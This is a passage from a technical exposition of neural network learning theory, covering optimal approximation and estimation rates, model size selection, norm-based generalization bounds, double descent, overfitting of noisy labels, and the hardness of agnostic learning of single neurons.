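For targets of smoothness s, the approximation error of ReLU networks with width m and depth L is of order (m²L² log m)^(−2s/d), and their metric entropy is of order m²L² log m. Call m²L² log m the capacity. The terms match when

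capacity = n^(d/(2s+d)),

and the error is then of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Nagler proved this rate for every s and d, for fully connected networks with clipped outputs and any distribution of inputs on the unit cube. Any mix of width and depth works if it gives the network the right capacity. The number of weights grows as n^(d/(2s+d)) at fixed depth, up to a logarithmic factor, but only as the square root of that at fixed width.

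Earlier results for ReLU networks had extra logarithmic factors, except in one special case. For targets with one input and smoothness 1, the best earlier bound for very deep, fully connected networks was of order (log n)⁶·n^(−2/3). With a million examples, n^(−2/3) is 0.0001 but (ln n)⁶ is about 7 million, so the bound is uninformative unless its constant is tiny. Ou and Bölcskei removed the logarithmic factor using networks of constant width and depth of order n^(1/6). Their proof relies on weights no larger than 1, which keep the metric entropy small.

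The table compares several kinds of target, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms left out. For Barron's class, the capacity is the number of nonzero weights.

| Target | Error | Capacity at n = 1 million | Error at n = 1 million | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of a fixed architecture with W weights | W/n | W | W/1 million | 2 times |
| 2 inputs, s = 2 | n^(−2/3) | 100 | 0.0001 | 2.8 times |
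| 20 inputs, s = 2 | n^(−1/6) | 100,000 | 0.1 | 64 times |
| 20 inputs, s = 20 | n^(−2/3) | 100 | 0.0001 | 2.8 times |
| 20 inputs, Barron's class | n^(−11/21) | 720 | 0.0007 | 3.8 times |

These smooth targets lie between −1 and 1, so always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1. For 20 inputs and s = 2, a million examples reduce the worst-case error only to about 0.1. A target built from functions of two variables with s = 2 would have the rate in the second row even with 20 inputs, if composing them does not reduce the smoothness. Schmidt-Hieber proved such rates for compositions, up to logarithmic factors.

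### Why no method does better on smooth targets

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can improve on the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) in the worst case, and the bump construction from the previous section shows why. With bumps of height κ there are about κ^(−d/s) cells, so each contains about n·κ^(d/s) examples. Telling an upward bump from a downward one takes about σ²/κ² examples, because the noise has variance σ². With fewer, the learner gets the direction wrong in a large share of the cells, and its error stays of order κ². The two counts are equal when κ² is of order (σ²/n)^(2s/(2s+d)).

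Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron generalised this argument. For a class of bounded targets, under a mild condition, the best possible error is κ², where κ solves

κ² = (metric entropy of the targets at distance κ)/n.

The architecture does not appear in this equation. As Ou and Bölcskei explain, networks reach the limit if they approximate every target to within about κ and their metric entropy is at most a constant times that of the targets. If the networks' entropy is larger by a logarithmic factor, the error bound also grows by a logarithmic factor. The same conditions apply to other methods, and approximations that combine a few elements from a large fixed dictionary of functions can also learn at the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors.

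### Fewer units with more precise weights

The entropy counts distinguishable networks, and an architecture can have many of them either because it has many weights or because each weight can take many values. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, showed that a designer can exchange one for the other without changing the order of the error. They fix the depth at 19 and store each weight in B binary digits. For targets of smoothness s up to 1, the error has the optimal order whenever

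m²B is of order n^(d/(2s+d)).

At fixed depth, a network of width m with B bits per weight has roughly m²B bits in total, so width can be traded for precision. The weights can take only the values −1, 0 and 1 while the width grows with the sample size, or, at the other extreme, the width can stay at 2d + 3 while the weights become more precise. Width can be traded against the largest allowed weight T in the same way, with log(mT) in place of B, up to constants.

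For example, take two inputs and s = 1, so that the budget m²B is √n if we set the constant to 1. With a million examples, the budget is 1,000 bits, which allows a width of 22 with two-bit weights or a width of 7 with about 20 bits per weight. With 100 million examples, it allows a width of 71 with two bits or a width of 7 with about 200 bits. Standard computer arithmetic uses at most 64 bits per number, so the narrow network soon becomes impractical. If the designer increases the size of the weights instead of their precision, a width of 7 requires weights of up to about 10⁸⁷.

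This exchange is not possible with ReLU networks, because along any line a ReLU network of fixed width and depth has a bounded number of straight pieces, however large its weights. Li and colleagues therefore designed a different activation, which equals 2^z − 1 for negative z and a triangular wave between 0 and 1 for positive z. Scaling up a unit's input makes it oscillate more.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a single unit of this kind has infinite pseudo-dimension if its weights can have any size and precision, so no finite sample is enough to learn with it in the worst case. The error bounds hold only because the designer limits the size or precision of the weights. Counting the weights alone would underestimate how much data such a network needs.

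### Choosing the size from data

The formulas for the best size contain C_f or s, which are properties of the unknown target, and a wrong guess at them can make the error much larger. With two inputs and a million examples, the best capacity is 100 if s = 2 and 1,000 if s = 1. Assuming the wrong one of these values makes the error about five times as large as necessary. Most of the extra error comes from estimation if the designer assumes the target is rougher than it is, and from approximation if they assume it is smoother.

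The training loss does not reveal the best size. A wider network contains every narrower one of the same depth, so its lowest training loss is never higher. In the x² example, the fitted network has an expected training loss of about

0.01 + 1/(180k⁴) − 2k × 0.01/n,

because a fit with 2k parameters removes part of the noise from the sample. With 1,000 examples this is 0.00994 for four pieces and 0.00980 for ten, although ten pieces have twice the error on new inputs. Adding 4k × 0.01/n corrects for this and turns the training loss into an estimate of the risk, 0.0101 for four pieces and 0.0102 for ten. Statisticians know this correction as Mallows's C_p.

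For networks, a count of parameters is a less reliable measure of how much noise the fit can absorb. Barron bases the penalty on the length of a code for the weights. Every network θ on the grid, of any size, gets a positive number ℓ(θ), and the sum of e^(−ℓ(θ)) over all of them is at most 1. One can read e^(−ℓ(θ)) as the prior probability of the network. The learner then minimises

training loss + λ·ℓ(θ)/n

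over all weights and all sizes together. If the labels lie in an interval of length b and λ is larger than 5b²/3, the expected error is at most a constant times the lowest value that any network on the grid reaches for

mean squared distance from the target + λ·ℓ(θ)/n.

The constant is 7 for λ = 2b² and 2.5 for λ = 3b².

So the learner does about as well as if it had known the best size in advance. Including the number of units k in the code adds only about 2 ln(1 + k) to its length. For a network of 60 units this is 8, while encoding the 1,300 weights adds about 18,000 at a million examples. The learner can also handle an unknown C_f by trying a series of bounds on the output weights and adding a similar small penalty for each, so Barron's bound of order C_f·√((d ln n)/n) still holds.

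Barron relates this method to two others. Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation arranges the architectures in a nested sequence and adds to each training loss a bound on the gap between training loss and risk. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle picks the network that gives the shortest total code for the weights and for the labels given the network. With normal noise, Rissanen's principle suggests λ = 2σ². If the labels span an interval of length 1 and σ² is 0.01, then λ is 0.02, while Barron's theorem requires λ to be more than 1.67. A penalty that large favours networks smaller than the best one, but Barron notes that he had no proof for the smaller value when the noise is not normal.

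The simplest alternative is to set aside some examples as validation data, train networks of several sizes on the rest, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. The derivation of the oracle inequality also applies to this selection, with the M trained networks as the finite class. Selecting among them adds a term of order (ln M)/n to the bound, where n is the number of validation examples. This term is small even for hundreds of candidates.

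In the x² example with 1,000 validation examples, the validation loss of a single network fluctuates by about 4.5·10⁻⁴, more than the differences we want to detect. We can still compare networks because the noise is the same for all of them and largely cancels when we subtract one loss from another. The difference between the losses with three and four pieces fluctuates by about 6·10⁻⁵, while the true gap is 3·10⁻⁵. We will therefore often pick three pieces instead of four, but this increases the loss by only 3·10⁻⁵. We will usually rule out two pieces, which have an error of 3.9·10⁻⁴.

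### The assumption about training

All these bounds assume that training comes very close to the lowest training loss for the chosen architecture. If training stops at a loss Δ above the minimum, Δ appears on the right-hand side in the first step of the derivation, and the bound on the sample error rises by 2Δ. Ou and Bölcskei allow Δ up to the approximation error, and Nagler allows Δ up to n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

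These tolerances are strict and tighten as the sample grows. For x² with 1,000 examples and four pieces, the approximation error is 0.2% of the training loss. With 100,000 examples and ten pieces, it is 0.006%. Outside the realizable setting, the learner cannot check whether it has met the tolerance, because the lowest possible training loss is unknown.

The balance between approximation and estimation also leaves out any effect of network size on training. If a larger network reaches a low training loss more easily, the best size in practice can be larger than the size that balances the two terms.

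## What happens when the network has more weights than there are examples?

A network with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, and bounds that count its weights guarantee nothing. Many such networks still predict well. To explain this, theorists bound the size of the weights instead of their number, and they study which network a training method produces among the many that fit the sample.

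With a VC dimension V of 10 million and n = 50,000 examples, even the realizable rate V/n is 200, which is useless as a bound because an error rate never exceeds 1. A sharper proof would not help, because a bound that covers every network with zero training error has to allow for networks that only guess. Zhang and colleagues trained standard deep networks to zero training error on completely random labels (recalled in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019), and no predictor beats guessing on new random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that good predictions from networks with zero training error do not contradict the classical theorems, whose conditions fail here because the class is not simple and the learner does not give up any fit for simplicity.

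### Bartlett's bound

In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, Bartlett proved in 1996 that a generalization guarantee need not depend on the number of weights if the weights are small. He studied networks of sigmoidal units trained on labels of 1 and −1, in which the ℓ1 norm of each unit's incoming weights (the sum of their absolute values) is at most A. Replacing a hidden unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, adds weights without changing the network's function or requiring a larger A.

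The VC dimension does not take the restriction on weight size into account, because dividing the output unit's weights by 1,000 changes no signs and so leaves every classification the same. Bartlett therefore used the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the networks can label in every possible way with outputs at least γ above or below a reference level for each input. Small weights make such outputs hard to produce. Networks with one hidden layer, bounded weights, and any number of units have an infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension.

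Fix a margin γ, and let D be the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h in the class has an error rate of at most

(share of training examples where h has the wrong sign or |h(x)| < γ) + √((2/n)·(D ln(50en/D) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ))).

For L layers and inputs between −B and B, D is at most of order B²(cA)^(L(L+1)) ln(d)/γ^(2L), up to further logarithmic factors, where c is a constant. The width does not appear in this bound. Training with squared loss tends to produce the required margins because it pushes outputs towards 1 and −1. If the average squared error on the sample is 0.01, at most 4% of the examples can have an output with the wrong sign or an absolute value below 1/2.

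The proof uses Maurey's sampling argument, as Barron's approximation theorem does, to show that a wide layer with small weights is close to a much narrower one. If the layer's units have outputs between −1 and 1 and A = 5, a rescaled average of about 2,500 randomly drawn units comes within a mean squared distance of 0.01 of the original layer, even if that layer has a million units.

The bound gets worse with depth, growing as A^(L(L+1)/2), which for A = 2 is 8 with one hidden layer (L = 2) and about 33,000 with L = 5. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* gives a newer bound for ReLU networks, of order K√(L + ln(d + 1))/√n, where K is the product of the layers' weight norms. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) explains that limiting this product also limits how fast the output can change with the input. But if every layer has norm 2, K is 32 for five layers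 and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that norm-based bounds tend to be vacuous for networks with more weights than examples, and can even be larger for networks that predict better.

### A norm budget in place of a network size

Norms give sharper results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If unit i has output weight a_i and a vector w_i of incoming weights, define the norm of the network as

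M = |a₁|·‖w₁‖ + … + |a_k|·‖w_k‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

For networks with one input, if the biases are left out of M, as in Parhi and Nowak (2021), *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, then M is the total change in the function's slope, provided no two units bend at the same point. The slope of x² rises from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, so a piecewise linear approximation needs an M of at most 2, however many pieces it has. Fitting 1,000 evenly spaced noisy examples of x² exactly, by joining neighbouring examples with straight lines, requires an M of about 200,000 at the noise variance of 0.01 used earlier. A limit on M well below that therefore prevents a network of any width from fitting the noise exactly.

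Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, restated the balance between approximation and estimation in these terms. They include the biases in w_i. For the network with the lowest training loss among those with norm at most M, after clipping its output, the error is at most a constant times

approximation error + n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3))·M^(2d/(2d+3))·log(nM).

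The second term, the estimation error, does not depend on the width k and is close to M/√n for large d. For targets of smoothness s below (d+3)/2, the approximation error is at most on the order of max(k^(−2s/d), M^(−4s/(d+3−2s))). Extra width therefore never worsens this bound. A larger norm budget M lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, as a larger network did in the earlier analysis.

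The two terms match when M is of order n^((d+3−2s)/(2d+4s)), as long as the width is at least of order n^(d/(2s+d)). The error then has the optimal order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to a logarithm. Here are the values for a million examples, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out:

| Target | Smallest sufficient width | Best norm budget M | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, s = 2 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.0001 |
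| 2 inputs, s = 1 | 1,000 | 180 | 0.001 |
| 20 inputs, s = 2 | 100,000 | 240 | 0.1 |
| 20 inputs, limit of networks with norm at most 1 | 620 | 1 | 0.0006 |

In the first row, a network with a million units and four million weights has the same guarantee as one with 100 units.

The last row is the norm-budget version of the noisy realizable setting. The target is a network within the norm budget, or a limit of such networks, so M can stay fixed as n grows. The error still falls only as n^(−23/43), or roughly 1/√n, instead of 1/n, because the budget allows networks of any width. A norm budget also changes which targets belong to the class, since it excludes networks of the right architecture with very large weights.

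### Weight decay as the trade-off variable

In practice, designers rarely set a norm budget. They add a penalty of (λ/2)·(sum of squared weights) to the training loss, which is called weight decay. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this amounts to penalising M. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged, so the weights can be rescaled to minimise the sum of squares. If a unit has |a| = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, half its sum of squares is 8.5. Rescaling so that both equal 2 reduces this to 4, which is the product |a|·‖w‖. At the minimum, every unit has |a| = ‖w‖, and the penalty equals λM.

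Because M is a sum of absolute values, the penalty can push many units' contributions to exactly zero. Parhi and Nowak showed earlier that, if the network also has an unpenalised linear part, some minimiser needs at most n − (d + 1) units. Adding units beyond that number does not lower the minimum penalised loss.

Yang and Zhou proved that weight decay reaches the same rates as the best norm budget if λ is of order n^(−(d+3+2s)/(2d+4s))·log n. With two inputs and a million examples, this is about 3·10⁻⁵ for s = 2 and 6·10⁻⁶ for s = 1, ignoring the logarithm. A larger λ increases the approximation error, as a smaller network would, and a smaller λ lets the network fit more noise. A designer would normally choose λ with validation data, as with the network size.

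When the target is a limit of networks with bounded norm, Parhi and Nowak proved that training with weight decay on n examples with d inputs gives an error of order n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithms. Methods whose predictions are linear in the training labels, including kernel methods, can do no better than n^(−3/(d+3)) in the worst case. At these rates, with 20 inputs, halving the error takes 3.7 times as many examples with weight decay and at least 200 times as many with a linear method.

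Results for deeper networks are less complete. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) studied weight decay in deep networks, but according to Yang and Zhou its rates become optimal only as the depth goes to infinity. All of these theorems assume that training finds the lowest penalised loss. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves without that assumption that gradient descent on deep ReLU networks can reach optimal rates when the width is at least a polynomial in the depth, n and d.

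### Double descent in a model that we can solve

Without a penalty, the error can rise and then fall again as a network grows. Hastie and colleagues showed how this happens in linear regression. In their model, the label is a weighted sum of many independent features with variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². The learner sees only p of the features, which contribute variance b² to the target, and the others contribute κ². Here p corresponds to the network size and κ² is the approximation error.

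For p below n, the learner uses ordinary least squares. When n and p are large, its error, meaning its risk minus the label noise, is

κ² + (σ² + κ²)·p/(n − p).

The missing part of the target raises the error in two ways. The learner cannot predict it, which adds κ² to the error. It is also independent of the features the learner sees, so it disturbs the fit exactly as label noise of variance κ² would. With n = 1,000, p = 500, σ² = 0.1 and κ² = 0.4, the error is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, compared with 0.1 if the target were inside the model. Half of the difference is the missing part itself and the other half is the noise it adds. More data reduces only the second half. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.43, compared with 0.005 for a target inside the model.

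For p above n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares, and its error is

κ² + b²·(1 − n/p) + (σ² + κ²)·n/(p − n).

The middle term arises because n examples determine the coefficients in only n of the p directions, and the learner sets the rest to zero. The last term shrinks as p grows, because the fit spreads the noise over more coefficients and each one changes less.

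The table compares two targets of variance 1, with n = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1. In the broad target, the first 500 features contribute 0.6 of the variance and the next 1,000 contribute 0.4, split evenly within each group. The narrow target depends only on the first 500 features, which contribute equally.

| Features p | κ², broad target | Error, broad target | Error, broad target, tuned penalty | Error, narrow target |
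|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 900 | 0.24 | 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 990 | 0.20 | 30 | 0.56 | 9.9 |
| 1,100 | 0.16 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 1.1 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Both errors rise sharply near p = n, where exactly one set of coefficients fits the sample and the noise can make those coefficients very large. For the broad target, the squared norm of the fitted coefficients is about 1.1 at p = 500, 31 at p = 990 and 0.9 at p = 1,500. As p grows past n, the error falls a second time, a pattern that Belkin and colleagues named double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least to work by Opper three decades earlier.

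The larger model does better only for the broad target. With 1,500 features, its error is lower than that of the best model with fewer than 1,000, because the extra features capture part of the target that would otherwise act as noise. For the narrow target, 500 features already capture everything, and going to 1,500 makes the error five times larger. In general, when the features have equal variance and the target is inside the model, the best size is always below n. Going past n can help only if the target has more variance than the noise. Past n, a model that already captures the whole target beats a constant prediction of zero only when p/n exceeds S/(S − 1), where S is the variance of the target divided by that of the noise. Here S = 10, so p must exceed about 1,110.

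The penalty in the fourth column is proportional to the sum of squared coefficients, as in weight decay. Hastie and colleagues proved that, in this model, the best penalty beats the exact fit at every size, and that cross-validation can find it when n is large. The best penalty also removes the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly argues that double descent need not appear in neural networks under standard practices such as early stopping, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a nonlinear model's complexity. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore work out the test error as a function of the weight norm in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*.

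If each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, and the target depends on those variables, adding features averages out the measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues found that in this case the error keeps falling as the number of features p grows beyond the number of examples n, and that for very large p the exact fit is as good as any penalised one.

These formulas apply to a neural network only if its weights move so little during training that the output is nearly linear in them, and if the resulting features behave like Gaussian ones. The model leaves out feature learning, which networks usually do. The missing part of a real target is a fixed function of the same input, so treating it as independent noise is an approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading double descent as a rule that larger models always generalise better.

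### Are exact fits to noisy labels harmful?

In the realizable setting a perfect fit is the goal, and the debate is about noisy labels. Two exact fits to the same noisy sample can have very different errors. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, the target is zero and the noise has variance 0.1. One ReLU network joins neighbouring examples with straight lines. Its mean squared error is two thirds of the noise variance, about 0.067, and more examples do not lower it. Another network outputs zero except for a triangular spike at each example, one millionth wide and tall enough to reach the label. Its error is only about 0.00003 because the spikes cover a thousandth of the interval.

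For regression, Mallinar and colleagues call overfitting benign if the excess risk goes to zero as n grows, tempered if it settles at a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. The spiky network is close to benign, and the straight lines are tempered. Copying the label of the nearest training example is a classical tempered method. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that its classification error, with plentiful data, is at most twice the lowest possible.

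A small norm does not guarantee a harmless fit. The straight lines have the smallest total slope change of any exact fit, about 600,000, while the spikes need about two billion. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for norms that measure the size of a function's derivatives up to a certain order, which must lie in a range that depends on the number of inputs. If the labels are noisy, the inputs are spread fairly evenly and the target is smooth, every exact fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an error above a positive constant, however large n is. A function with such a norm cannot return to the target quickly after passing through a noisy label, so it is wrong on a surrounding region of volume about 1/n. A constant fraction of the n examples have such regions, so their total volume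 does not shrink as n grows. The lower bound weakens as the allowed norm grows, so the result does not rule out a harmless fit with spikes.

Most results showing benign overfitting in neural networks require far more inputs (d) than examples (n). Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Kornowski and colleagues on two-layer networks, for data in which every correct label is the same and some labels are flipped. There, overfitting is benign if d is at least of order n² log n, but only tempered if d is 1. For 1,000 examples, n² log n is about 7 million. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for linear regression with the smallest ℓ1 norm, whether overfitting is benign can also depend on whether the inputs are Gaussian.

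In *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) studied networks that add up many small sigmoidal subnetworks, whose number grows as a power of n. They proved that gradient descent on all the weights, from a random start, brings the training loss within 1/(n log n) of the lowest value that any function can reach. They also proved that for every large n there is a data distribution on which the trained network has an expected error of at least 1/6. In this distribution, the target is zero everywhere and the labels are 1 or −1 at random. A network of this architecture can represent the zero function, so the error comes entirely from fitting the noise.

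Their distribution puts the inputs on a finite set of points. Suppose there are n equally likely points. About 37% of them appear exactly once in the sample, and there the network outputs about 1 or −1 when the correct answer is 0, which alone adds about 0.37 to the error. With a continuous distribution, a new input almost never coincides with a training input, so a narrow spike does no harm. Here, new inputs often land on the spikes. Kohler and Krzyżak use this difference to explain why their result does not contradict that of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov, who found an exact-fitting method with optimal rates for inputs whose density is bounded above and below. The hard distribution in the lower bound can also change with n. If the set of points stayed fixed, each point would eventually appear many times and the network would average its labels.

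Kur and Rakhlin (2021), in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*, found a necessary condition for harmless fits. They study least squares over a convex class of bounded functions that contains the target. If the error of least squares is far below the level set by the complexity of the whole class, then even a small neighbourhood of the target must be nearly as complex as the whole class. A large class and a simple target are therefore not enough without many functions close to the target that can fit the noise, as the spiky functions do. Otherwise, least squares has to choose a function far from the target to fit the noise. The theorem does not cover networks of a fixed size, because they do not form a convex class.

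Experiments are closer to the tempered case than to either extreme. *Deep lifts* (2026) notes that exact fits to noisy labels typically settle above the lowest possible risk, and its own guarantee for networks that fit corrupted labels also levels off above that risk. Whether it is better to stop training before the exact fit seems to depend on the network. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs on a training set in which 20% of the images were cars with fixed random labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse on new images as they memorised the random labels, but large, competitive ones did not benefit from stopping early. Fitting the noise eventually does harm in the shallow networks that theorists have analysed so far, and no theorem yet explains why large networks avoid this harm.

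## Can the best network be found in reasonable time?

For a single neuron, the answer depends on where the labels come from. If a neuron produced them, with or without mean-zero noise, simple algorithms come within ε of OPT in time polynomial in the input dimension d and 1/ε. If the labels are arbitrary and the inputs are Gaussian, polynomial-time algorithms reach a constant multiple of OPT, but known algorithms that guarantee OPT + ε take time d to a power that grows as ε shrinks. Larger networks can be hard to learn even in the realizable case, since two hidden layers can make the problem hard without any noise.

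### An AND of a few inputs is already hard

A conjunction is a yes-or-no rule such as "x₁ and x₄ and not x₇", where each of the d inputs is 0 or 1, and a single threshold unit can compute it. In the realizable setting, a learner can start with all 2d possible conditions and delete each one that a positive example violates. The conjunction of the remaining conditions fits the whole sample.

In the agnostic setting, the learner still needs only a modest amount of data. There are about 3^d conjunctions, since each input can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent. With d = 100, the natural logarithm of that number is 110, so on the order of a million examples are enough for ε = 0.01. But the learner has to find the best of 5·10⁴⁷ conjunctions.

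Kearns and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time learner can do this if it must output a conjunction, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge family of problems thought to be intractable. They start from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets that together contain every object. With 9 objects and 10 sets, their translation works as follows:

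- Each set becomes one input variable.
- Each object becomes a negative example, with 0 for the sets that contain it and 1 for the others.
- Each set also becomes a positive example, with 0 for that set and 1 for the others.
- The all-ones input is a positive example with probability 1/2, which makes negated variables too costly to use.

A conjunction that includes a set's variable correctly rejects every object in that set, but it wrongly rejects the set's own positive example. With these probabilities, each rejected positive example adds 1/400 to the risk, while accepting even one object adds more than 1/20. The best conjunction therefore corresponds to the smallest cover, and a learner with ε = 1/800 has to find it.

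The target here is a simple rule that labels an example positive if at most one input is 0. The theorem holds even if the learner knows this rule, so the difficulty comes from the optimisation rather than a lack of information. The proof covers only proper learners, because an improper learner could just output the rule. For improper learners, Kearns and colleagues showed that learning conjunctions agnostically is at least as hard as learning an OR of many ANDs without noise, which is thought to be hard.

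The difficulty comes from having many inputs. With one input, Kearns and colleagues found a fast agnostic learner for functions made of s polynomial pieces. To fit j pieces to the leftmost i examples, it tries every starting point for the last piece and combines that piece with the stored best fit of j − 1 pieces to the examples before it. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with one input computes a function of this kind, except that its pieces must join up.

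### Gradient descent on one neuron

A neuron with weight vector w outputs σ(w·x), where σ is its activation function. Gradient descent on the squared loss repeatedly moves w by a small multiple of the average of

(y − σ(w·x))·σ′(w·x)·x,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. Let v be the weights of the best neuron and let r = y − σ(v·x) be the part of the label that it misses, so the average of r² is OPT. A small step brings w closer to v if its inner product with v − w is positive. Write z = (v − w)·x and Δ = σ(v·x) − σ(w·x). The inner product is then proportional to

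E[σ′(w·x)·Δ·z] + E[σ′(w·x)·r·z].

The first term is never negative if σ is non-decreasing, because Δ and z then have the same sign. If a neuron produced the labels, with or without mean-zero noise, r averages to zero at every x and the second term is zero. Gradient descent then keeps approaching v until the two neurons agree wherever the slope is not zero.

*Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) turned this into a guarantee of OPT + ε from about 1/ε² examples and about as many steps. For strictly increasing activations such as the sigmoid, the guarantee only requires bounded inputs. For ReLU, the inputs must also be spread out, meaning that their density in any plane through the origin stays above some positive constant near the origin.

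ReLU needs this extra condition because its slope is zero for negative inputs. Suppose x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and the labels are max(0, −x), so the problem is realizable with w = −1. If training starts at w = 0.5, only positive x produce a gradient. Their labels are 0, so w shrinks toward 0 and the risk never drops below 1/6. Frei and colleagues start at w = 0 and treat the slope there as 1, so the first step uses every example and moves w in the right direction. They also cite Yehudai and Shamir, who found a realizable problem on which gradient descent from a random start keeps the risk above a fixed constant with high probability.

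### Why the loss stops at a multiple of OPT

When the labels are arbitrary, r can be correlated with the inputs, and the second term can pull w away from v. Suppose the slope of σ always lies between γ and Λ, and let H = E[σ′(w·x)·Δ²]. The first term is at least H/Λ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term has size at most √(OPT·Λ·H)/γ. So the first term is larger as long as

H > Λ³·OPT/γ².

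Since the slope is at least γ, the mean squared distance between the two neurons is at most H/γ. Progress is therefore guaranteed only until that distance falls to about (Λ/γ)³·OPT. The risk is at most twice this distance plus twice OPT, which gives a bound of O(OPT) + ε, where O(OPT) is a constant times OPT.

For ReLU, γ is 0 and this argument fails, because z can be large where Δ is zero. The second term is then known only to be at most a constant times √OPT, and Frei and colleagues' guarantee for ReLU is O(√OPT) + ε. If OPT is 0.0001, √OPT is 0.01, a hundred times larger. They were unsure whether the square root reflects a limit of gradient descent or a weakness of the proof.

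A small example shows that gradient descent can really get stuck at a multiple of OPT. Take the leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.1 for negative ones, and let the target be 0.2x for positive x and |x| for negative x. The risk has two minima:

- at w = −0.97, the risk is 0.015, which is OPT;
- at w = 0.099, the risk is 0.172, about 11.6 times OPT.

With small steps, gradient descent from any positive weight ends at the worse minimum. If the labels instead come from the leaky neuron with w = −1, this minimum disappears, and gradient descent moves a positive weight through zero to −1.

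In this example, starting at w = 0 would lead to the better minimum. Frei and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a start at zero, bounds the risk by (12(Λ/γ)³ + 2)·OPT, or about 12,000 times OPT for this activation. For a sigmoid neuron the factor is about 160 if the inputs have length at most 1, but about 2·10¹² if they can have length 5, where the sigmoid is almost flat. These factors are called constant because they do not depend on d, n or OPT.

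### Better constants and unknown activations

Dropping the slope from the update improves the guarantee for ReLU. The algorithm then moves w by a multiple of the average of (y − σ(w·x))·x, which is gradient descent on a different, convex loss. Kakade and colleagues introduced this update in 2011 for labels produced by a neuron.

For ReLU and standard Gaussian inputs, we can calculate where the updates stop. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, and the |t| parts contribute nothing to the average because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric, the useful term E[Δ·z] is exactly ‖v − w‖²/2. The disturbing term E[r·z] has size at most √OPT·‖v − w‖. The update can be zero only if these terms balance, which requires ‖v − w‖ to be at most 2√OPT. The outputs of the two neurons then differ by at most 2√OPT in root mean square, so the square root of the risk is at most 3√OPT and the risk is at most 9·OPT,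 whatever the labels are.

Several papers extended guarantees of this type:

- Goel and colleagues had reached O(OPT^(2/3)) + ε for ReLU and Gaussian inputs in 2019. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues reached O(OPT) + ε for a wider family that includes the Gaussian. With an improper learner, they reached (1 + η)·OPT + ε for any fixed η > 0.
- Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, obtained a constant factor for a broad family of activations and under much milder assumptions on the inputs.
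- *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) covers ReLU neurons with any bias.
- *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) treats data from several groups, where the neuron has to do well under the least favourable weighting of the groups. The method is polynomial in the number of samples and steps, and the paper makes no attempt to optimise the constant.

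All of these learners are given the activation, at least for an ordinary ReLU. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm outputs a weight vector and an activation, with a risk of at most a constant times OPT, plus ε. The unknown activation can be any non-decreasing function with bounded slope, and the constant doesn't depend on that bound. The number of samples grows as d².

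Earlier methods alternated between fitting the activation and updating the weights, but an error in the estimated activation can turn the weight update in the wrong direction. The 2025 algorithm searches for the direction without estimating the activation. If the current w is slightly off, then among examples with nearly the same value of w·x, the labels still tend to rise along the part of v that w is missing. The algorithm measures this correlation for each value of w·x, combines the results in a matrix, and uses it to find which way to turn w.

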